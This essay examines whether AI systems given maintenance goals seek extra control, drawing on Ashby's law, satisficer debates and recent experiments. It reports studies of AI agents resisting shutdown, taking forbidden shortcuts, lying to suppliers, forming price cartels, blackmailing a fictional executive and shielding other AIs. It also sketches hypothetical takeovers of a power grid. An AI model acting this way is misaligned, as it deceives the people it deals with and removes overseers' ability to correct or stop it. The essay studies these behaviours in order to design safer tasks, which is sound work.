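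Empowerment measures how much the AI could affect the temperature, while a good regulator uses its responses to keep the temperature steady. If the store always stayed at 5 °C, its temperature record would contain no information about the AI's actions, however high the AI's empowerment was.

Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment because it depends on an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even. It can also be equal in two states even though one gives the agent more control over its path. But empowerment doesn't require choosing reward functions, which makes it easier to compare with Ashby's law.

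Unpredictable events lower empowerment, and people cause many of them. Suppose staff leave the store's door open half the time, which warms the stock by 4 °C, while the compressor can cool it by 4 °C. With the compressor off, the stock ends up at 5 or 9 °C, and with it on, at 1 or 5 °C. If the AI can't tell whether the door is open, a reading of 5 °C could follow either action. This happens half the time, so its empowerment is half a bit. Locking the door would raise it to 1 bit. A sensor on the door would also raise it to 1 bit, because the AI would know in advance what each action would achieve. With the sensor, the staff could still come and go.

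An AI can therefore gain variety, and even empowerment, without gaining power over anyone else. Giving it a compressor with four settings instead of two raises both by 1 bit. It also raises power as Turner and colleagues measure it. If each temperature has an independent random reward and the AI can hold whichever it chooses, the average best reward rises from 2/3 to 4/5. This change doesn't reduce what anyone else can do, though some other changes do.

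| Change to the store | What the AI gains | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor with four settings | Finer control of the temperature | Only the cost |
| Battery | A response to power cuts | Only the cost |
| Priority on the grid | A supply during shortages | Electricity that they would have had |
| Sole control of the door | Fewer disturbances | Free access to the store |
| Ability to block a shutdown | Uninterrupted operation | The means to stop the AI |

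Ashby's inequality covers the AI's gains but not people's losses. Whether more variety for the AI means more power over people depends on how the AI's choices and theirs affect each other.

The two coincide when the AI's responses use a scarce shared resource. Suppose a hospital generator can supply four units of electricity. If the AI may use at most one, it has two settings (zero or one), and the rest of the hospital can always use zero to three, which is four settings. If the AI may use up to three, it has four settings, and the rest of the hospital can count on only two. The AI has gained 1 bit of variety and the other users have lost 1 bit.

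They can also coincide when other people cause the disturbances. If a nurse may open the door at any time, and neither buffering nor a sensor can prepare the AI for that, its remaining option is to restrict the nurse.

Conflict over the essential variable itself has the same effect. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses power as a result. One person's power comes at another's expense only when they want different things and won't give way.

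Even the compressor with four settings can then give the AI power over someone. Suppose the manager moves the vaccines elsewhere and opens the door to warm the store for cleaning. A compressor with two settings may be too weak to counteract the warming, but with four, an AI that still aims for 5 °C can cancel it completely. If the AI instead accepts the manager's new target, the four settings give the manager finer control of the temperature.

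## What do AI agents do when given upkeep tasks?

AI agents with tasks that resemble upkeep seldom seek extra control. Two studies from 2026 gave agents chances to take control that they didn't need or weren't allowed to have. On average, the agents took it in about 5% of cases or fewer, most often when researchers had blocked the approved way of finishing the task. Shutdown tests from 2025 found far more resistance, but it fell sharply when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority.

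An agent with an upkeep task can go wrong in three ways. It can fail to hold the variable, so that the stock in the vaccine store gets warm. It can turn upkeep into maximization and cool the stock further and further. Or it can acquire control in order to hold the variable, and might take over the grid to keep the stock at 5 °C. Only the third failure would support the five-step argument. All the agents in these experiments are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and act by writing commands or messages.

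### Holding a number steady

The experiment closest to a pure maintenance goal comes from *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which asked two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a number within 10 of a target. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the number then changed by a random amount between −5 and 3. The model couldn't subtract, but the random changes lowered the number by an average of 1 per step, so the model could correct any excess by adding nothing. The model earned one point for each unit it added and, whenever the number was out of range, lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target. Each model played ten games of 100 steps, and both usually kept the number close to the target.

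The models did much worse when they had to keep two numbers on target, even though neither number affected the other. In one game, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of the numbers until it was 227 above its target. In another, it kept raising its additions by 5, up to 325 in a single step, and the number ended nearly 11,000 above its target of 100. In the step where it added 325, the model earned 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for being out of range.

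This maximization differs from the kind that the argument for power-seeking predicts. An AI that followed steps 3 and 4 would maximize its chance of keeping the number in range, so it would have no reason to push the number out. GPT-4o mini behaved more like a store AI that kept cooling the vaccines after they had frozen. The models also had no way to reduce the random changes in the games, so the games can't test whether an agent would try to control the source of a disturbance.

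Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures by reading the records and didn't report how often each kind occurred. Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones, which are far more capable and may not fail in the same way.

### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has newer results from a longer task. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was simple, but their performance often got worse over long runs. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It must pay a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, as they might for the vaccine store.

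Vending-Bench agents have to keep the machine stocked and the fee paid, which is upkeep, but their instructions are to maximize their bank balance. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents turn upkeep into maximization on their own. It does show how well they cope with a long series of disturbances and what they do to people while coping. The table gives results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, averaged over five or six runs per model.

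| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against competitors |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

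Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model.

Forming cartels is the closest these agents came to controlling a disturbance at its source. In one version of the test, several agents compete at the same location, so a rival's price cut can take away an agent's customers, and a price agreement prevents the cut. But Opus 5 was trying to make as much money as possible, so its behavior suggests that a maximizing agent may seek control over its competitors, which few people doubted. An agent that only had to keep the machine stocked and pay $2 a day would have much less to gain from a cartel. The most profitable model never lied, so even the maximizing task didn't require deception.

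A broader test of economic agents has the same limitation. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases and found safety violations in 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In some cases, the only pressure on the agent came from its own performance target, and further tests ran for 30 periods. But the violations cover many kinds of harm, so the rates don't show how often agents sought control.

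### Staying alive in a simulated world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gives agents an essential variable, energy, without telling them to maintain it. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on the Sugarscape simulation. They use energy at every step, gain it by finding food, and die if it runs out. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The instructions describe these rules but set no goal. The simulation therefore tests whether agents protect themselves without being given a task, which is closer to a test of Freestone's view that self-preservation comes first than of the claim that upkeep leads to it.

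In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These rates are all multiples of one-sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials, and "83 per cent" would mean five of them.

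Even the attacks may not count as power-seeking. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, classifies an attack to get the minimum needed for survival as self-preservation, and an attack by an agent that already has enough as power-seeking. So how agents behave when they have plenty is more informative than what they do when starving. In a world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Settling down is what Pihlakas hopes a homeostatic agent would do, and exploring is very different from seeking control.

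Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33 per cent for GPT-4o and three other models, but stayed at 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents that turned back seem to have given up the task to stay alive, which is almost the reverse of the argument for power-seeking, in which an agent stays alive to do its task. But turning back may not have lost them the treasure. The models that always complied got an average of 6.7 steps north, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached it.

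### Taking control to finish a job

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing steps 4 and 5, because they gave agents realistic computer work and real opportunities to gain control. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of a Linux computer. The jobs included maintenance, repairs and security, and each run had ten in a row. For every job, the researchers worked out the minimum access required and looked for any access beyond that. For example, an agent might create a user account as instructed but also give itself permanent administrator rights.

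Across 2,800 jobs, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between zero and about 5 per cent. AI judges reviewed the records, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for the judges' tendency to flag too much. When the researchers told models to seek power, the judges caught every case, so the low rates don't seem to come from an insensitive test. Azarm and colleagues found more resistance to goal changes than power-seeking. That could matter if a store's manager wants to change the target temperature.

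However, most of these jobs end within minutes. An agent that has to create one user account has little reason to secure the computer against future trouble. It might have more reason if it had to keep the computer running for years. The low rates show that current models don't often seek control by habit, but they are weaker evidence of what a maintenance goal would lead models to do.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the effect of need more directly. In one of its seven tasks, which resembles a budget cut at the vaccine store, the agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when money runs short. It may scale the service back or request more money, but it may not take credits from another team without approval. Other tasks tempt the agent to interfere with a scheduled shutdown so that its work can continue. Ten models did every task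 in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent), counting both runs where it was forbidden and runs where it was not. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Together they took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models.

In the version most relevant to Ashby's law, the approved route didn't work. This left the agent without enough permitted responses, like an AI that faces a long power cut with only a compressor. Use of the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points compared with the standard version, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The increase is the best experimental support for step 4, since agents sought more control when their permitted means were too few. But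 most of them accepted failure instead. The whole study recorded only 86 cases of shortcut use, so agents must have left the shortcut alone in at least seven out of ten runs where the approved route was blocked.

### Responding to a shutdown

Shutdown tests are relevant to step 5, in which the agent treats the people who could stop it as one more source of disturbance. In the best-known tests, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

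Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Thorstad notes that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that no model had to cause significant harm to continue.

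Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, with 1,000 episodes in each condition. They describe it in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*.

| What the researchers told the model | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until partway through the task | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
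| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes each. Palisade's clarifications worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test, so compliance depended on the exact wording.

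In the first row, the model complied immediately in 7 per cent of episodes. DeepMind counted the other 93 per cent as failures, though the model often just tried to save its work or submit its answers early rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful resistance. *SurvAIval* (2026) classifies self-preservation more finely, as arguing openly, delaying, misleading people or interfering with the shutdown itself, and separately records whether the shutdown still happens. For the vaccine store, an AI that asks for ten minutes to hand over to a thermostat is very different from one that can't be switched off.

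Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to finish their task and didn't know which instruction took priority, so the test gave little evidence of a survival drive. In the comments on their post, one of the researchers distinguished between narrow and general instrumental convergence. A model showing the narrow kind avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, while one showing the general kind tries to preserve itself whatever its task is. A commenter replied that the narrow kind is enough to worry about, because a model could work out in each new task that staying on would help.

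The argument about maintenance goals requires only the narrow kind. It also makes the last row of the table less reassuring. The models complied fully once their work was done, but an AI that has to keep vaccines cold indefinitely never finishes its work. A designer should care about the condition with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority, because it can still apply to such a task.

### Other explanations

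Even when an agent did go wrong, the upkeep task may not have been the cause. The model may instead have drifted, gradually losing track of its instructions over a long run. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start repeating the pattern of its recent actions. This fits GPT-4o mini's steady increases of 5, and a game in which Claude 3.5 Haiku only added 0 or 7. But the games with one number were just as long and rarely went wrong, so length alone can't explain the failures. Andon Labs found that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 worked at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of decline. Drift may therefore be less of a problem for newer models, at least on tasks of that length.

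Another possible explanation is that training taught the models to chase high scores. The number games may have triggered this habit by giving points for every unit added. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models learn to add up the rewards for different objectives, which can favour pushing one objective to an extreme. In a related game with two growing totals, telling the models to balance them helped but didn't prevent every failure. Azarm and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since their models exploited flaws in a task's tests more often than they sought power. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by comparing copies of the same model with different training.

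Agents may also be playing a role that the prompt suggests. Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 per cent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. But a model playing a role suggested by the prompt would also behave differently when the prompt changed. In the DeepMind test, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the episodes where it didn't comply. When the instructions had warned it about a shutdown, it failed to comply much less often, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those episodes.

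Ambiguous instructions explain most of the shutdown results, but not everything that looks like self-preservation. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other AI models from shutdown, even though the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal. These results are worrying if they reflect real tendencies, but they don't support the argument from upkeep, because an agent that cared only about its task would welcome a better replacement and have no reason to protect an AI it didn't need. Fortune also reports that Google DeepMind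 researchers found almost no self-preserving sabotage when prompts didn't emphasize goals.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary the range of disturbances or the length of an upkeep task and then measure how much control the agent seeks. Researchers could do this with a simulated vaccine store. The AI would run the compressor and could call a technician, but it could also ask for new permissions, email the grid's operator, restrict who enters the store, or try to delay its own replacement. The researchers would record how well it held the temperature separately from how much control it sought, since an agent can fail to hold the temperature without seeking control.

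They would then change one condition at a time:

- **Disturbances:** hot weather only, or also power cuts, broken parts and budget cuts.
- **Horizon:** instructions to run the store for a week, for a year or with no end date.
- **Buffering:** no battery, or one that outlasts every power cut.
- **Failure:** stock that the hospital can replace the next day, or stock that nobody can ever replace.

The simulation should last equally long in every condition, with only the stated horizon changing. Otherwise an agent with a longer task would also have more time to drift, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that extra time from the effect of the stated horizon. They should also give some agents the same tools but a different kind of goal, such as cooling a single delivery to 5 °C. In other runs, the extra control should be useless for keeping the store cold. Wiedermann-Möller and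 colleagues included a similar check by permitting a shortcut that didn't help.

If upkeep gives agents a reason to seek control, they should seek more of it when they face more disturbances that they can't otherwise handle, and less when a battery makes control unnecessary. A longer horizon should matter most when the stock is irreplaceable. If control-seeking comes from habit or role-play, it should stay about the same in all these conditions, including those where control is useless. The experiment would have to be large because the behavior is rare. Researchers would need about 430 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent at the usual significance level.

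## How can an upkeep task be set so that the demand for control stops growing?

Whoever sets the task can stop the demand for control from growing by limiting what the AI has to deal with. The best limits are extra buffering and replaceable stock, because they make the store easier for everyone to run. A reliability target such as 99 per cent is weaker than it looks, because it allows the AI to stop at 99 per cent but doesn't require it to.

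### Six ways to limit the task

In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses the word "task" only for a goal with bounds on space, time, effort and how completely an agent can fulfil it. An order to keep vaccines cold forever, whatever happens, has almost no such bounds. The table lists six ways to add bounds. The prices are illustrative figures for a store that holds £100,000 of stock and faces 32 kinds of disturbance.

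| Choice | What it changes | In the store | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the disturbances the AI must answer | The variety of disturbances the AI faces | The AI handles the 24 most common kinds and calls staff about the other eight | 30 hours of staff time |
| Widen the band, or allow some time outside it | The variety of acceptable outcomes | The stock may be outside 2 to 8 °C for 1 per cent of the time | £2,000 of discarded doses |
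| Add buffering | The disturbances that need any response | Thicker walls and a 24-hour battery | 10 hours of testing, besides the purchase |
| Make failure recoverable | The loss from each failure | Another hospital keeps a reserve | £1,500 of reserve doses that expire |
| Limit the goal to the AI's period of authority | The horizon | The manager renews the AI's job every three months | 20 hours of reviews |
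| Stop at a stated reliability | The failure rate the AI aims for | The AI adds no protection once the yearly chance of losing the stock is 1 per cent | £1,000 of stock, on average |

Buffering and a reserve reduce the total work. Naming the disturbances only moves work from the AI to other people, because the other eight kinds still happen. A hospital should therefore decide on the battery and the reserve first, then count the disturbances left to share out.

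Some of the choices need a second rule to work. One per cent of a year is about 88 hours, which might do little harm if spread over hundreds of door openings but could ruin the whole stock in a single heatwave. The pharmacist therefore also has to limit how long each warm spell may last. A short period of authority discourages long-term investment. If insulation costs £4,000 and saves £1,000 a year, an AI that looks only three months ahead counts only £250 in savings and won't buy it, so someone else has to plan for later years.

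### Stopping at 99 per cent

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a scene from *Fantasia* to make the same point as the example of the fortress around the paperclips. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Even if the broom gets no reward for extra water and is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability.

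The obvious remedy is to have the agent accept any plan that is good enough. Such an agent is called a satisficer, while a maximizer always takes the best plan it can find. Suppose the store's AI has four plans.

| Plan | Chance that the stock survives the year |
|---|---|
| Battery | 98.5% |
| Battery and spare compressor | 99.2% |
| Battery, spare compressor and priority on the grid | 99.7% |
| Battery, spare compressor and control of the grid | 99.99% |

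A maximizer would take control of the grid. A satisficer with a threshold of 99 per cent may choose any of the last three plans, and the threshold gives it no reason to prefer the spare compressor. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry about AI systems that don't try too hard, makes the same objection that a threshold permits modest plans without excluding extreme ones.

The AI may also be unsure whether it has reached 99 per cent. It has to rely on an estimate, because the store's own records would need to cover about 300 years without a loss to give 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 per cent. If the AI thinks a plan is equally likely to be 99.8 or 98.4 per cent reliable, its overall chance of success is 99.1 per cent, and it can stop. But if the manager told it to *make sure* that the reliability was at least 99 per cent, it would have a reason to keep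 investigating, perhaps with more sensors or access to other people's records. The threshold should therefore apply to the overall estimate, and someone other than the AI should check that estimate from time to time.

A rule that the estimate must never fall below the threshold would be worse. In an online discussion of satisficers, one participant pointed out that an agent under such a rule could shut out new information once its estimate reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower it. The store's AI, for example, might stop reading reports about wear in the compressor.

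### Do satisficers become maximizers?

That discussion followed a post by Stuart Armstrong (2011), *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself never lowers its expected value by becoming a maximizer, unless others punish it for being one, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected value. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer can reach its threshold most easily by becoming a maximizer and leaving the planning to its new self.

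A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected prize of nine. Sally can therefore meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

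One commenter replied that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance, including the refusal, without rewriting herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. But another commenter noted that this is true only when no lesser strategy is good enough. If several strategies pass the threshold, the agent can still choose among them by whatever rule it had. Sally has only one strategy that passes, while the store's AI has three plans.

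The pressure to maximize is therefore greatest when modest means can't meet the threshold. If the hospital demanded 99.9 per cent, the AI could meet the threshold only by controlling the grid. This fits the experiments in which agents took forbidden shortcuts more often after researchers blocked the approved route. A hospital should set a threshold that the AI can meet with the equipment and permissions it already has. Even then, becoming a maximizer would still be an acceptable way for the AI to meet the threshold. Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but may also approve of a maximizer's.

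Other commenters suggested penalizing an agent for overshooting its target, so that a maximizer would be a poor replacement for it. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, with an upper limit on its score, and they agreed that the rest of the dispute was about words. An overshoot penalty makes sense for temperature, since freezing ruins vaccines, but it is strange for reliability. A comment on *On wellunderstoodness* describes an AI that must maximize the chance of a full cauldron without exceeding 97 per cent. The AI takes over the world by a method with a 2 per cent chance of failure, then builds a machine that fills the cauldron about 99 per cent of the time, which brings the overall chance of a full cauldron to exactly 97 per cent.

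### Giving the AI a reason to be modest

The simplest solution is a rule for choosing among the plans that pass. The hospital could rank the plans from least to most effect on other people and tell the AI to take the first one that reaches 99 per cent. The AI would then buy the spare compressor and stop. Staff would have to keep the list up to date, and the yearly risk would be 0.8 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, which means losing about £790 more stock a year on average.

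A short, human-written list is probably safer than an instruction to minimize side effects. Arbital warns that an AI trying as hard as possible to reduce its impact might find extreme ways to do so, especially if the measure of impact is flawed. The list also has to cover delegation, or the AI could leave the grid to a second AI, much as the lazy AI left the fortress to its copy.

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" limits extreme plans without having to list them. Instead of choosing the best plan, it picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent, weighting each plan by how likely it would ordinarily be. Since it picks from a hundredth of the possibilities, it can make any plan at most 100 times as likely as it would ordinarily be. If an ordinary operator would try to take over the grid one time in a million, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000.

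That is reassuring for a single job but less so for upkeep. If the AI made a fresh choice every day, the chance of at least one takeover attempt in 10,000 days (about 27 years) could be as high as 63 per cent. A quantilizer would suit the store better if it chose a plan once and then kept to it.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that, in the simplest case, make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. The choice of variable matters, because an even chance of 1 °C or 9 °C would meet a target of 5 °C for the expected temperature, but either temperature would spoil the vaccines. If the target were a 99 per cent chance of the vaccines surviving, the AI could meet it by choosing at random between the battery alone and the plan with priority on the grid, picking the second five times in twelve. Such an agent has no reason to push the chance above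 99 per cent, but it too needs a further rule that favours modest plans.

### Goals with a set point

With Pihlakas's squared penalties, an AI works first on whichever objective is furthest from its target, or set point. Suppose the store's AI should keep the stock at 5 °C and interrupt the staff once a day, but the stock is at 6 °C and the AI has been interrupting the staff five times a day. The penalties are then 1 and 16. Correcting the temperature would reduce the total penalty by 1, while making one fewer interruption would reduce it by 7, so the AI should cut an interruption before it corrects the temperature. If the penalties grew in proportion to the distance, each correction would reduce the total by the same amount, and the AI would have no reason to work first on the objective furthest from its target.

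The main objection is that an agent with a set point is still maximizing something. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostasis, the biological regulation on which Pihlakas's proposal is based, as reducing "drive", the mismatch between an animal's present state and a stable one. An ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm can solve this problem if it is rewarded for reducing the mismatch. The set point changes what the agent maximizes, but the agent may still act to make staying there ever more certain.

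The squared penalty shows where this incentive comes from. On average, the penalty for temperature is

(average temperature − 5)² + variance.

If the average is exactly 5 °C and the standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the penalty is 0.25. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 °C lowers the penalty to 0.01, so the AI gains from precision that the pharmacist doesn't need. A penalty that starts only outside the band removes nearly all of this gain, because a normally distributed temperature with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C almost never leaves it.

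Rare disasters such as floods don't follow that distribution, so an incentive to guard against them remains. Pihlakas accepts that guarantees against future risks can be an unbounded objective, but would have the AI stop adding guarantees, such as the walls around the paperclips, once its effort was worth more elsewhere. Balancing objectives in this way protects only what someone has included in them, so it does nothing for the grid's other customers if no objective concerns them.

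Balancing objectives is also hard. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that designers usually add objectives together with fixed weights, and that in practice one of them tends to dominate. Squared penalties can have the same effect in an emergency. If the stock warmed to 25 °C, the temperature penalty would be 400, and the AI would accept up to 20 extra interruptions a day to remove it. That might be right for phone calls to a technician, but limits such as not breaking into the grid operator's computers should be fixed rules that the AI can't trade against the temperature. The language models did much worse with two target numbers than with one, which also suggests that designers can't yet assume an AI will balance objectives well.

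### Where the leftover disturbances go

Any disturbance the AI isn't allowed to handle can still reach the vaccines. Ashby's inequality applies to the store as a whole, so something else has to deal with the eight kinds the AI hands over. A simple thermostat can take over if the AI crashes. Staff can respond to a broken part, a long power cut, a missed delivery or a budget cut. A flood or a fire would destroy the stock, but the reserve at the other hospital would replace it. Nobody has prepared for the remaining kind, such as a fault in all the thermometers at once, so the vaccines spoil if it happens.

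Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment. Rules that keep a delivery company's drivers in line with its goals also restrict how they can respond to trouble on the road. Similarly, if the hospital forbids the AI to order parts, it needs a person who can order them at three in the morning. Without one, the rule makes the store less reliable, even though it makes the AI safer.

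### Can people take what the AI hands over?

*The Queen's Dilemma*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, claims that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". A reader asked how this followed, and guessed that humans were the regulator and the AI was the source of disturbances. The author meant something broader, a world full of advanced AIs that constantly disturb human life, in which people need some channel for correcting the effects. In either case, the law limits only people who have to counteract the disturbances themselves. It doesn't show that they will have too few responses, since that depends on how many disturbances need different ones.

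*Requisite Variety*, a forum post about human oversight, considers a favourable case in which an AI reports truthfully, recognizes every problem and asks people for a decision only when it is unsure. Even then, people may fall behind as the system grows, unless they find ways to think faster. Oversight could also remain possible if the number of important decisions per day stayed constant, which the post calls extremely lucky, or if the AI needed only a finite amount of guidance.

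In the vaccine store example, people could fall behind. Suppose each store hands over one problem every 50 days, and a technician can solve six a day. One technician can then look after 300 stores. With 400 stores, eight problems arrive each day and the backlog grows by two. Even with 300 stores, if a heatwave causes problems at 100 of them at once, the last will wait about 17 days, long after its 24-hour battery has run out. Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a company that can easily answer one request for information but not a thousand at once.

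It helps if one response works for many problems. For example, a technician can move the stock to another hospital after a broken compressor, a leaking roof or a long power cut. But the hospital would still need enough vans. Longer-lasting batteries would help more, because they would give the technician time to work through the queue.

People may also fail to use the responses they have. Chin and colleagues describe a May 2026 Starbucks Korea promotion that fell on the anniversary of a massacre and used a slogan many people found offensive. An AI tool had reportedly helped write the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but it gave the company little protection. Some signed without opening the attachments, none raised the historical problem, and the slogan was reportedly added later and never sent to them.

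Skills can also fade. In one trial that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of test problems after losing access to it, compared with 73 per cent for people who never had one. A technician who sees a serious fault only twice a year might similarly lose skills, so the hospital should count regular drills as part of what handing problems over requires.

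The payments company Klarna gave an AI assistant two-thirds of its customer service chats and cut back on hiring. Service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company began hiring people again. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps. For the store, this means keeping technicians who can handle rare problems, even after the AI has run for a year without their help.

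### Overseeing without matching every action

A manager can stay in control without responding to every disturbance. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock instead of directing each sheep. Choosing among four temperature ranges and switching eight permissions on or off takes only 10 bits, even if the AI adjusts the compressor thousands of times. But these settings give the manager control only if the AI follows them, which Ashby's law can't guarantee.

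*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes a similar division of labour, based on Ashby's homeostat, which changed its settings when it became unstable. An inner loop keeps the agent on course, and an outer loop revises the goal if the inner loop keeps failing. If the store's AI ran the outer loop, it might respond to repeated failures by widening the band or adding "secure the grid" to its duties. If the manager runs it, the AI has to report that it can't meet the goal, and the manager decides whether to buy a battery, accept more spoilage or close the store. The manager needs to do this only when failures persist, for example after three warm spells in a month.

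This kind of oversight can miss whether the AI met its goal by acceptable or unacceptable means. *Requisite Variety* quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's worry that people will end up judging advanced AI by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. The store's temperature log is another crude sign, because it would show a steady 5 °C whether the AI had used a battery during a power cut or had pressured the grid's operator into preventing one. To tell the difference, the manager would have to read the AI's messages, which takes staff time and gets harder as the messages multiply. Not giving the AI an email account takes less work, although someone else then has to write to the suppliers.
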